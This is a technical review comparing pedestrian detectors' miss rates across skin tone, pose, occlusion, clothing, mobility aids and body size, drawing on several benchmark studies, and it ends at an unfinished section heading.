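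An earlier study also reported that detectors did worse on dark-skinned people, but its result depends on how closely a box must fit. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and the closely related Mask R-CNN, all two-stage detectors, on BDD100K. When a hit required an IoU of 0.75, the average AP was 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people. The difference was about as large after they removed occluded people. When a hit required an IoU of only 0.5, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4, so the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around dark-skinned people.

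Li and colleagues use the 0.5 rule, so their small gaps for the two-stage detectors are consistent with this. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because Li and colleagues' skin-tone sample consists of the 3,513 people in the BDD100K training images whom paid online workers had labelled for Wilson and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison used a separate set of 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people. They conservatively calculated that a single model's AP for the dark-skinned group was uncertain by up to 17 points. They estimated that confirming a true difference of 5 points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people, all close enough to the camera for annotators to judge their skin tone.

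## Do pose, occlusion and clothing weaken every camera detector alike?

Labels for age, gender and skin tone need human judgement, which keeps the samples small. Pose is easier to label because a program can work it out from the positions of a person's joints. Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled pose this way for 194,909 pedestrians in 34,720 images from EuroCity Persons and ran eight detectors on all the images. Every detector missed people more often when their legs were hidden or together, and when they stood side-on rather than facing away. These gaps varied widely between detectors, and much of the variation seems to come from training images and bounding-box conventions rather than detector design.

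Five of the eight are pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons: ALFNet, CSP, MGAN, F2DNet and a version of Cascade R-CNN. The other three are versions of YOLOv12, a general one-stage detector that uses attention. The small YOLOv12-S and the larger YOLOv12-X were trained only on COCO. The third is YOLOv12-S after additional training, with 25 passes through the CityPersons training images.

### Labels from body joints

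For each person taller than 60 pixels, the dataset gives the positions of 17 joints, whether each joint is visible, and the direction the body faces. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used fixed rules to turn these into labels. A person's legs count as apart if either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, or if the lines from hip to ankle diverge by more than 10 degrees and cross above the ankles. The other 38.9% of the sample are labelled legs together. An elbow counts as bent only if it bends by at least 90 degrees, so the "straight" group (74.7%) includes many people whose arms are moderately bent. People within 60 degrees of facing the camera are front views, people within 60 degrees of facing away are back views, and the remaining 31.3% are side views.

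The leg label is meant to separate standing from walking, but a single image doesn't always show the difference. A walker's legs are together as they pass each other, and a knee bent towards the camera can look straight.

A joint counts as hidden whether an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body covers it. This matters most for the head, because a person seen from behind has a hidden nose and eyes, yet the detectors found these people more reliably than anyone else. The "hidden nose" group therefore mixes easy back views with people whose heads are behind something.

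### Shared directions, different sizes

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with legs together than with legs apart, 4.9 points higher for straight elbows than for bent ones, and 6.3 points higher for side views than for back views. Hidden joints made a larger difference. On average, the miss rate for people with a hidden ankle, knee or hip was 21.1 points higher than for people with the same joint visible. The average gap was 12.2 points for the wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. These gaps overlap, because a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee too.

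The table shows how four of the gaps vary between detectors. The side-against-front column is the side-against-back gap minus the published front-against-back gap.

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle hidden | Left shoulder hidden | Side against back | Side against front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 34.11% | +28.7 | +15.7 | +9.8 | +5.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.63% | +6.4 | +5.2 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
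| CSP | 25.14% | +16.8 | +13.6 | +10.1 | +6.7 |
| MGAN | 41.87% | +31.8 | +15.5 | +9.2 | +5.0 |
| F2DNet | 11.42% | +11.7 | +9.3 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.79% | +32.7 | +14.7 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.90% | +32.9 | +13.7 | +2.8 | −0.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned | 22.94% | +20.9 | +12.7 | +7.9 | +4.0 |

All eight detectors did worse with a hidden ankle than with a hidden shoulder, and worse on side views than on back views. Side views were not clearly harder than front views for every detector. The gap was close to zero for both YOLO models trained only on COCO, and slightly reversed for the larger one, although Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe it as a common weakness. This difference between detectors is one of the more useful in the table because people seen from the side are often crossing the road.

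Body size in the image doesn't explain why the gaps run in the same direction across detectors. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only people taller than 110 pixels, about half the sample, no gap changed direction. The average leg gap hardly changed, at 6.7 points, while the gap between side and back views grew from 6.3 to 7.7 points.

In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau trained a classifier to recognise pedestrians only from factors that make people hard to see, such as occlusion and low contrast. They then looked for people the detector missed who should have been detectable. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, these misses pointed to biases in the training data concerning pose, ethnicity and location, so poor visibility probably doesn't fully explain why detection varies with pose.

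The ranking of body parts is less certain than the averages suggest. In *Semantically grounded explainability for pedestrian detection using anatomical proportions and grid-based visualization*, Galdi and Giot (2026) altered images of pedestrians instead of sorting people by which parts happened to be hidden. Their detector's attention concentrated on the legs, but hiding the upper body lowered AP the most, from 86.5 to 35.3. This result and the averages can both be right, because on real streets one hidden shoulder often means only that a person has turned sideways, with the head and chest still visible, while covering the whole upper body hides much more.

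### Comparing detectors that miss equally many people

Some of the variation in the table comes from differences in overall miss rate. Cascade R-CNN misses so few people that its gaps can't be very large. But the three YOLO models and CSP at a threshold of 0.25, and F2DNet at 0.5, all miss between 19% and 25% of people overall, so these five can be compared at similar miss rates.

Within this group, the gap for a hidden left shoulder is similar across detectors, at 12.7 to 14.7 points. The gap for a hidden left ankle varies more, from 16.8 points for CSP to 21.2 for F2DNet and 32.9 for YOLOv12-X. The order is almost reversed for the gap between side and back views, which is 10.1 points for CSP, 6.2 for F2DNet and 2.8 for YOLOv12-X. The two detectors with the largest ankle gaps and smallest side-view gaps never trained on CityPersons. The other three did, and their designs are quite different.

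CSP and YOLOv12-X also miss almost the same share of people at a threshold of 0.75, 52% and 51%. CSP has the smaller leg-position gap, 5.4 points against 15.7, but the larger side-against-back gap, 13.6 points against 6.6, so neither has smaller gaps overall. The division by training set is less clear at this threshold because F2DNet's ankle gap also becomes very large.

Two detectors with such different profiles might each detect people the other misses in some poses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report miss rates for groups, not how often both detectors miss the same person, so their results can't show whether CSP finds the people with hidden legs whom YOLOv12-X misses. Comparing the detectors' outputs for the same 194,909 people would answer this.

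### One architecture with two profiles

YOLOv12-S gives the cleanest comparison because only its training changes. After fine-tuning on CityPersons, its gap fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points for a hidden left ankle, from 25.8 to 16.4 for a hidden left hip and from 16.0 to 10.0 for a hidden left wrist. The gap for leg position also shrank, and the gap for straight elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3 points at a threshold of 0.75. But the gap between side and back views rose from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the gap between side and front views rose from 0.4 to 4.0.

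The fine-tuned model missed slightly more people than before at the 0.25 threshold, so a lower overall miss rate can't explain the smaller gaps. Chance in the choice of pedestrians can't explain them either, because the side and back groups each have about 60,000 people. The study has only one fine-tuning run, and a second might give somewhat different figures. Even so, the fine-tuned YOLOv12-S resembles F2DNet, a different design trained on CityPersons, more than it resembles its earlier version.

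Differences in how the datasets draw their boxes may explain part of this. COCO boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, whereas CityPersons and EuroCity Persons boxes enclose the whole body. If a car hides someone from the hips down, a model trained on COCO may find the person but draw a box too short to count reliably as a hit. Fine-tuning on CityPersons would teach the model to extend the box to the ground. A hidden shoulder rarely shortens the box, which would explain why the shoulder gap barely differs between detectors that differ so much on ankles.

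The results at a threshold of 0 fit this explanation. At that setting the analysis keeps every box, however low its score, so a badly fitting box can cause a miss but low confidence alone can't. Cohen's h for a hidden right ankle was still at least 0.5 for both untuned YOLO models, but less than 0.2 for the fine-tuned one.

Box shape could also account for the larger side-view gap. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Detection*, note that CityPersons boxes have a fixed ratio of width to height, while EuroCity boxes do not. In CityPersons the width is always 0.41 times the height. Someone who stands side-on might be 100 pixels tall and only 25 wide. A predicted box 100 pixels tall and 41 wide would have an IoU of 0.61 with the true box. If the predicted box were 10% taller and proportionally wider, the IoU would fall to 0.50. People seen from the front fill more of the predicted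 width, so the same height error leaves a higher IoU. CSP, which in its standard version predicts only height and derives width from it, has the largest side-view gap in the table.

This is an inference from the numbers, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test it. They could test it by rescoring the same boxes with a looser rule, such as an IoU of 0.3 or the distance between centres. If the ankle gap for YOLOv12-X then fell to the level of the other detectors, the original difference would matter little for braking, because the car would detect the person either way.

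Some of the leg-position gap may reflect a weakness on half-hidden people rather than on standing people. The dataset gives positions even for hidden joints, so when a car covers someone's legs, the annotator has to guess their position. If annotators tend to guess that hidden legs are straight, the "legs together" group will contain more hidden people. At a threshold of 0.25, the leg-position gap was larger for YOLOv12-X (12.1 points) and YOLOv12-S (11.4) than for MGAN and F2DNet, and these four detectors rank in the same order on hidden ankles. Repeating the comparison with only fully visible legs would settle whether occlusion explains part of the gap.

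### Had Cascade R-CNN seen the test images?

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest biases of the detectors they tested. They took the model from Pedestron, a public library of pedestrian detectors, and say it was trained on CityPersons. They tested it on the combined training and validation images of EuroCity Persons, so the result would overstate the model's performance if it had also been trained on EuroCity Persons.

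The Cascade model that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used had very probably trained on more than CityPersons. The model list in CVML's copy of the *Pedestron* library gives only one Cascade model for CityPersons with the backbone they name, HRNet. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-positive levels, is 7.5 on the "reasonable" subset and 28.0 on heavily occluded people. A follow-up by Hasan's group, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), reports the same two scores for a model trained first on Wider Pedestrian, a large collection of street and surveillance images, then on EuroCity Persons, and finally on CityPersons. A model trained on CityPersons alone scored 11.2 and 37.0. The list doesn't state the training history, so the match isn't proof, but the scores clearly don't fit a model trained only on CityPersons.

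Hasan and colleagues also provide a fairer comparison. They gave Cascade R-CNN and CSP the same backbone, trained both on the same images and tested them on EuroCity validation images, which were not in the training set. The table shows the log-average miss rates.

| Detector | Training images | At least 65% visible | 20% to 65% visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | CityPersons | 17.4 | 49.3 | 31.9 |
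| CSP | CityPersons | 19.6 | 56.4 | 36.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | EuroCity Persons | 6.9 | 33.1 | 26.2 |
| CSP | EuroCity Persons | 19.4 | 57.3 | 37.9 |

When trained on CityPersons, the two detectors lose a similar amount to occlusion, 32 and 37 points. In the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, CSP's gap for a hidden ankle was more than two and a half times as large as Cascade R-CNN's. The figures aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, but most of Cascade R-CNN's apparent advantage probably comes from its exposure to EuroCity. That exposure may have inflated Cascade R-CNN's results more than this table suggests, since Khoshkdahan and colleagues also tested on training images.

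CSP gained almost nothing from training on EuroCity, which would make sense if its boxes kept their fixed proportions. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) offers another explanation for why CSP adapts poorly to new streets: as a one-stage detector, it lacks the step in which Cascade R-CNN realigns image features with each proposed region. In EuroCity images, the researchers saw CSP miss blurred, dimly lit, small and half-hidden people whom Cascade R-CNN found. Design may well matter, but it seems to affect how well detectors handle occlusion much less than the headline comparison implies.

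### Clothing and skin colour

None of these experiments covers clothing, but Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) include it in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, along with age, gender, skin colour, blur and, where the dataset provides it, occlusion. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and labelled the cut-out with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions. A program then searched for attributes, and pairs of attributes, with unusually high error rates.

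Each of three models was tested on a different dataset. Faster R-CNN was tested on BDD100K, and SETR, a transformer that assigns a category to every pixel, on street images from Cityscapes. Panoptic-FCN, which also separates individual objects, was tested on railway scenes from RailSem19. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the worst slices of the data for Faster R-CNN and SETR, while the notable weakness for Panoptic-FCN was age.

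The detectors failed much more often in these slices than on average. Faster R-CNN failed on about 6% of all pedestrians, but on 22% in the worst of its top five slices, which contained 14% of the people. SETR failed on about 1.5% overall and 10% in its worst slice. Panoptic-FCN failed on more than half of all pedestrians and on an estimated 100% in its worst slice.

The task, the model and the images all change together, so we can't conclude that Faster R-CNN and SETR share a weakness on clothing colour and that Panoptic-FCN has a different one. Gannamaneni and colleagues point to the images, noting that BDD100K has many night scenes and Cityscapes is rather grey, while the railway scenes are brighter. Dark clothing could easily be harder for any model to see in BDD100K and Cityscapes.

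The lists of weak slices also provide little evidence about attributes missing from them. A search for the worst slices can miss a substantial gap if other gaps are larger, and Li and colleagues found a large age gap for Faster R-CNN. Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed pedestrians who cover few pixels, partly because small size would otherwise have dominated the search. That filter probably removed children more often than adults.

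The labels from CLIP are also unreliable. The researchers checked 60 examples per attribute by hand and found that the "young" label was correct for 69% of the people who received it in BDD100K, but only 42% in RailSem19, the dataset where age stood out. For dark skin, the figures were 82% in BDD100K and 55% in Cityscapes. CLIP also identified bright clothing on only 23% of the people wearing it in Cityscapes and 30% in BDD100K.

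Gannamaneni and colleagues correct the error rates for CLIP's labelling mistakes. If CLIP's "young" group is more than half adults, for example, the observed error rate lies between the true rates for young people and adults, and the correction estimates the two separately. The correction is exact only if a detector is no more likely to miss people whom CLIP mislabels. Their experiments show that this doesn't always hold, which is unsurprising because a dark or blurred figure is difficult for both CLIP and the detector. In their simulations with poor labels, the correction sometimes overestimated the true error, so the 100% error rate for Panoptic-FCN calls for particular caution.

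A stronger test of clothing would combine the two approaches by labelling the EuroCity pedestrians' clothing and running several detectors on all of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues mention an earlier pipeline, Fair-PED (2025), that uses CLIP to evaluate pedestrian detectors' fairness on visual attributes. CLIP could label clothing colour at that scale, but its recall can be as low as 23%, so human annotators would need to check far more than 60 examples per attribute.

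## Do transformer detectors have different weaknesses?

The two largest attribute comparisons, by Li and colleagues and by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, included no member of the DETR family. The closest detector they included was YOLOv12, which uses attention. Tests of DETR and its successors are smaller, and most report AP rather than miss rates. These detectors generally have trouble with the same groups as other detectors, including children and people who use canes. All the transformer detectors did worse than the other detectors on only one group, people using walkers, and that result comes from a single small test.

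### Canes, walkers and wheelchairs

People who use mobility aids are rare in common datasets (Mohr, 2022, *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety of Mobility Aid Users*). To fill part of this gap, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026, *PMMA*) filmed volunteers in a Montréal car park with a camera on a four-metre pole and annotated more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian. The volunteers were graduate students who took turns using canes, walkers and wheelchairs, so they may not have moved like people who need these aids.

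Liu and colleagues took seven detectors pretrained on COCO and trained them on the same images. Four are transformer detectors, namely DETR and three later models based on it (Deformable DETR, DINO and RT-DETR). The other three are Faster R-CNN, YOLOX and CenterNet, a one-stage detector that locates each object by its centre point.

Liu and colleagues almost certainly cite the wrong paper for DINO, which is the name of both a transformer detector and a method for training a backbone on unlabelled images. Their reference list cites the training method, which draws no boxes, but they describe their DINO as a one-stage transformer detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. Their code page, DatasetPMMA's *PMMA dataset processing and training document*, also lists it among the models they trained in MMDetection, a toolkit that includes the detector.

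The table gives the AP for each category, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it rewards boxes that fit tightly.

| Category | Faster R-CNN | CenterNet | YOLOX | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a cane | 8.7 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 44.2 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 40.5 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| Walking with a walker | 52.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
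| No mobility aid | 36.5 | 38.5 | 44.1 | 23.1 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Resting with a walker | 48.6 | 47.9 | 53.9 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Pushing someone in a wheelchair | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.9 | 26.3 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| Pushed in a wheelchair | 59.7 | 55.1 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 64.3 | 35.9 | 50.7 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 62.2 | 46.0 | 72.2 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 34.9 | 59.0 |
| Pusher and wheelchair user as one group | 74.0 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 42.2 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 60.8 |
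| Average | 49.4 | 44.4 | 49.5 | 30.4 | 47.4 | 27.8 | 40.0 |

Every detector scores between 4.7 and 14.0 on cane users. This is the worst category for every detector except DINO, which does slightly worse on people walking with walkers.

### How similar are the rankings?

A rank correlation measures how far two detectors agree on which categories are hard. It is 1 if they rank all nine categories in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The formula is

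ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of categories.

Six of the nine categories have the same rank with YOLOX and Deformable DETR. People pushing empty wheelchairs have the second-lowest score with YOLOX and the fourth-lowest with Deformable DETR. People walking with walkers and people without aids each differ by one rank. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/720, or 0.95. For YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, the squared differences add up to 10, and ρ is about 0.92. By this measure, YOLOX is slightly more similar to Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, than to Faster R-CNN.

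The same calculation for all 21 pairs gives values from 0.65, for DINO and Faster R-CNN, to 0.98, for YOLOX and RT-DETR. The average is 0.89 for pairs of transformer detectors, 0.87 for pairs of other detectors and 0.85 for mixed pairs. Knowing that a detector uses a transformer therefore helps very little in predicting which categories will be hard for it.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN all have their four highest scores on the same four wheelchair categories, in the same order. Three of those categories cover the same scenes, because Liu and colleagues drew one box around the pusher, one around the person in the wheelchair and one around both. The scores agree less on the other five categories, where the correlation with YOLOX falls to 0.70 for Deformable DETR and 0.50 for Faster R-CNN, although five categories are too few for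 a precise estimate.

The test set also has little variety for its size. Its 77,462 annotated boxes come from only 52 tracks, each following one person or group through a video. In the longer test video, 17,383 boxes of people without aids come from nine tracks. A detector that does poorly on one volunteer's coat could fail in thousands of frames, so small score differences mean little.

### Mislabelled cane users

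A low AP for cane users can come from wrong labels as well as missed people, because this test also requires a detector to choose the right category. If a detector draws a perfect box around a cane user but labels it "pedestrian", the scoring counts a missed cane user and a false alarm for a pedestrian, even though an emergency braking system would still have the box it needs.

Mislabelling seems to explain much of the result. Liu and colleagues found that all seven detectors had similar confusion matrices, which show how often a detector mistakes one category for another. The detectors often confused cane users with people without aids, and wheelchair users with walker users. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cane is too thin to detect easily.

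The box counts also suggest mislabelling. In the longer test video, YOLOX combined with a tracking program produced 70,864 boxes, not far above the 64,678 that the annotators drew. However, it labelled 30,304 of its boxes as people without aids, while the annotators gave only 17,383 that label. Loose boxes are a less likely explanation for the low cane scores, because the AP for cane users is still between 11.2 and 26.5 when a hit requires an IoU of only 0.5.

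Familiarity with the scene may also matter. Liu and colleagues also scored how well each detector and tracker found people and followed them from frame to frame. The best score for cane users was below 10% in one test video and above 60% in the other, which had also supplied training images. Those images probably showed the same volunteers with the same canes.

The seven detectors therefore share a weakness in recognising canes, but we don't know whether they also miss cane users more often than other people. Liu and colleagues could find out by merging the nine categories into one, so that any well-placed box counts as a hit, and then calculating the miss rate for each original category.

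The label does matter for some uses, such as a traffic light that gives slower walkers more time to cross. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Object Detection and Tracking Methods for Transportation Applications*, Liu (2026) also trained detectors on video from a real Montréal intersection. The detectors were too inaccurate for him to study how people with and without aids crossed the road, so he traced the pedestrians' paths by hand.

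### Differences within the transformer family

People walking with walkers are the only category in which Faster R-CNN, CenterNet and YOLOX all score higher than all four transformer detectors. Faster R-CNN scores 52.2 and Deformable DETR scores 23.8. The gap remains at the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, where they score 71.6 and 33.1.

This could be a weakness of transformer detectors, but the evidence is limited. If the seven scores in a category were in random order, the three non-transformer detectors would take the top three places one time in 35, and this could happen in any of nine categories. DETR and DINO also score poorly in most categories. Some of the difference may again come from labels, given the confusion between walkers and wheelchairs. Liu and colleagues report that Deformable DETR had the highest average recall overall, 64.7% against 58.8% for Faster R-CNN. Average recall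 still requires the right label, but unlike AP it doesn't penalise false alarms. Deformable DETR may therefore have found many of the walker users but given other labels higher scores.

DETR has the most obvious weakness on small figures, with an AP of 0.0 and an average recall of 0.3% for boxes of up to 32 by 32 pixels. Its successors do better. Deformable DETR scores an AP of 22.2 on these boxes, ahead of Faster R-CNN at 19.8 and YOLOX at 14.8, though CenterNet leads with 46.9.

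Much of DETR's low overall score comes from loosely fitting boxes. Its AP for a pusher and wheelchair user treated as one group is 42.2 on the strict measure but 91.5 at an IoU of 0.5. At that threshold, its average AP over all nine categories is 60.7, slightly above RT-DETR's 59.3. The strict ranking therefore understates how well DETR finds people.

The occlusion results are harder to interpret because "full occlusion" also includes people standing in the shadow of trees. DINO has the highest AP for people in full view, 57.1, but the lowest for fully occluded people, 5.7, compared with 8.3 to 11.2 for the other detectors. DINO may have trouble with shade rather than with hidden bodies.

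Even under partial occlusion, AP falls for every detector, from 45–57 to 10–13. But Faster R-CNN's average recall rises from 82% to 88%, so missed people can't explain its lower AP. A more likely cause is the scoring program, which may count every correct box around a fully visible person as a false alarm if it keeps only partly hidden people as targets.

Recall is more informative here because it doesn't depend on false alarms. DINO's recall falls from 58% for people in full view to 29% under full occlusion, while the other detectors stay between 63% and 81%. This is the study's strongest evidence that one detector has a weakness the others lack. But two other transformer detectors, Deformable DETR and RT-DETR, don't share it. DINO's training may be the cause, since DINO came last overall although it normally outperforms DETR and Deformable DETR on COCO.

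### Small figures in two other tests

Two further studies compared transformer detectors with others by the size of the figure. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) recorded streets, pavements and cycle paths in Gothenburg while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter. They trained YOLO11, Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR on the same images, at nearly the same resolution, and tested them on scenes not used in training. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) used thermal cameras at a road junction and compared RT-DETR with several YOLO versions on 12 categories: people without mobility restrictions, ten groups such as wheelchair users and people with strollers, and cars.

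Both studies call a box "small" if its area is below 96 by 96 pixels, but the Gothenburg images are three times as wide as the thermal images. A box counts as "large" from 288 by 288 pixels in the Gothenburg images and from 96 by 96 in the thermal images. The scores are therefore comparable only within each study.

| Study | Detector | Small | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, pedestrians | YOLO11 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 59.7 |
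| | Faster R-CNN | 27.9 | 72.6 | 49.9 |
| | RF-DETR | 43.8 | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| Thermal, all categories | YOLOv9-E | 75.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| | YOLOv8-X | 72.2 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| | RT-DETR, larger version | 69.1 | 89.5 | 88.6 |

In Gothenburg, RF-DETR was ten points better than YOLO11 on large pedestrians but no better on small ones. The pattern was similar in the thermal study, where RT-DETR matched YOLOv9-E on large objects but scored 6.4 points lower on small ones. But some YOLO versions did no better on small objects. YOLOv10-X scored 69.1, the same as the larger RT-DETR.

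All the detectors do worse on small figures, and adding a transformer detector doesn't reliably fix this. Neither study reports miss rates by age or mobility aid, so any effect on children is an inference.

Rasch and Pai also report that RF-DETR did better than YOLO11 on people partly hidden by objects or cut off by the edge of the image. They illustrate this with example images but give no scores for different levels of occlusion. The advantage could also come from model size, since their RF-DETR has about 135 million parameters and YOLO11 has 57 million.

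### Children in fog

The most direct evidence on age comes from a 2024 study. Pathiraja and colleagues took a version of DETR trained on COCO and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator that let them change the pedestrians and the weather while keeping the streets the same. They filled the simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time.

DETR did worse on small bodies, which represented children. In clear weather, average recall differed by up to 9.5 percentage points between body sizes and by up to 4.7 points between genders. In the thickest fog, these differences fell to 5.0 and 2.3 points. Fog lowered recall for everyone, so the smaller differences don't mean that DETR became safer for children.

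DETR was less confident about small bodies than larger ones when they were far from the car, but not when they were close. This fits the body-size explanation for the age gap. DETR's gap runs in the same direction as in the eight detectors Li and colleagues tested, but its size can't be compared with theirs because Pathiraja and colleagues ran no other detector on the simulated scenes.

Pathiraja and colleagues' skin-tone results were inconsistent. On FACET, a collection of photographs with labels for perceived skin tone, DETR generally found lighter-skinned people more often. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, DETR found darker-skinned people more often. In the simulator, skin tone made little difference, although they had only one character for each tone.

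Pathiraja and colleagues speculate, based on maps of DETR's attention, that it attends to the whole person rather than to exposed skin. If so, transformer detectors might be less sensitive to skin tone than other detectors. But Li and colleagues also found small skin-tone gaps in detectors that don't use transformers, so the simulator result doesn't require an explanation specific to transformers.

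### Older people and wheelchair users

A more recent comparison includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities, but doesn't report results for each group separately. Aly and ElAarag (2026), in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, designed a traffic light that stays green longer when a camera detects someone from one of these groups on the crossing. To choose a detector, they trained five models on the dataset from Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022), *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*. The dataset contains 1,646 boxes around children, 815 around elderly people, 942 around people with disabilities, such as wheelchair users, and 2,529 around other pedestrians.

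At an IoU of 0.5, YOLOv12 had an AP of 75.6, YOLOv5 74.6 and YOLOv11 74.1. Faster R-CNN scored 65.9 and SSDLite, a small one-stage detector for devices with little computing power, scored 55.8. None of the five belongs to the DETR family, though YOLOv12 uses attention. It scored only one point higher than YOLOv5, which first came out in 2020.

These averages hide any differences between the groups. The comparison between designs is also uneven, because Aly and ElAarag trained the YOLO models for up to 500 passes through the data, with heavily varied images, but gave Faster R-CNN at most 100 passes and much less variation.

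The traffic light simulation shows why scores for each group would be useful. YOLOv12 had a recall of 74%, so the simulation gave it a 26% chance of missing a vulnerable pedestrian in each video frame, regardless of who the person was or whether it had missed them in the previous frame. Under that assumption, it would miss someone for ten frames in a row, or a third of a second, about once in 700,000 times. But a detector that fails to recognise a particular kind of wheelchair could miss its user in every frame, so the light would never extend for them.

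### Detectors that take a text prompt

Open-vocabulary detectors find whatever a user describes in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. One of them, Grounding DINO, extends the transformer detector DINO (*A Holistically Point-guided Text Framework for Weakly-Supervised Camouflaged Object Detection*, 2025). Another, YOLO-World, builds on the one-stage YOLO design, so comparing the two could help separate the effect of a transformer from the effect of a text prompt.

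Existing tests on street scenes address a different problem. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted computer-generated objects into photographs of roads and asked both models to find an "object on the street". It also tried other prompts with Grounding DINO, including one that listed objects, animals and people, but did not compare groups of pedestrians.

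A fair test on pedestrians would use the same prompt for every group. If the prompt were "person" for one group and "child" for another, a difference in miss rates could come from the wording as well as from the children's appearance. The same detector might also have different gaps between groups when the prompt changes.

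## Why do different architectures share some weaknesses and not others?

Two detectors with different designs usually receive the same kind of image, and they may have learned from the same photographs, labelled under the same rules. A weakness that comes from these shared factors should appear in both detectors, while one that comes from a particular step inside a detector may be absent from a detector that works differently. Researchers have rarely separated these causes in pedestrian detection, so much of the evidence comes from work on other objects or on image classifiers.

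### Too little information in the image

A distant child may cover only a few hundred pixels. If those pixels don't distinguish the child from a litter bin, no detector can tell them apart, whatever its design. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) found that all three detectors it examined on COCO missed far more small objects than medium or large ones. Combining detectors may not help. *Detect2Rank* (2014) merged the output of three older detectors, but the score for the worst size group didn't improve because all three had missed most of the small objects.

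The best evidence on modern detectors comes from *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which used a GPT model to label cars and pedestrians in the KITTI street images with attributes such as visibility and background clutter. It grouped these objects into slices by combinations of three attributes and measured how well each detector's boxes fitted the objects in each slice. The worst tenth of slices for YOLOv8, RTMDet-X, ViTDet-L and CO-DINO (a relative of DETR) overlapped by 86% on average, whereas random selections would overlap by about 10%.

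YOLOv8 was trained on KITTI and the other three on COCO, so shared training images can't fully explain the overlap. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the inherent difficulty of the task. However, the 86% figure overstates the amount of independent evidence. With 20 attributes, one half-hidden pedestrian would belong to 1,140 slices, so a few difficult people could put hundreds of slices at the bottom of every detector's list. The figure is also based on how well boxes fit on average, so it doesn't show whether the detectors missed the same people.

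Missing information in the images can't fully explain shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with different architectures tended to fail on the same images, but that their errors overlapped with human errors barely more than expected by chance. If the images had contained too little information, people should have failed on the same ones.

Some misses also depend on tiny changes in the image. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) tested Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on video and found that they behaved inconsistently on frames that look almost identical. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) found that a version of Mask R-CNN detected some objects only after they added noise to the images. Noise removes information, so the original images must have contained enough to detect these objects. A second detector is more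 likely to find a person missed for this reason than one who is barely visible.

### The same training images

During training, a detector adjusts its parameters to reduce its total error over all examples. If only 100 of 100,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, the detector can get nearly everyone else right without learning much about wheelchair users. Another design trained on the same images gets the same 100 examples, so it can end up with the same weakness. Unlike a lack of pixels, a lack of examples of a rare group has an obvious remedy, which is to add more.

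Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RTMDet-X with 500 extra images chosen to match its weakest slices, and its mean AP rose from 65.1 to 68.3. Using 500 random images instead raised it only to 65.5. Some of these weaknesses therefore came from the training data, even though other detectors shared them. The gain is an average over cars and pedestrians, so it doesn't show how much any group of pedestrians benefited.

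Adding images for one group can also make a model worse on others. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on such bears rose from 50% to 88%, but its accuracy on unrelated groups where it was also weak fell from 83% to 79%. In the YOLOv12 comparison by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, fine-tuning a pedestrian detector similarly narrowed the gap for hidden ankles but widened the one for side views.

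### Pre-trained backbones

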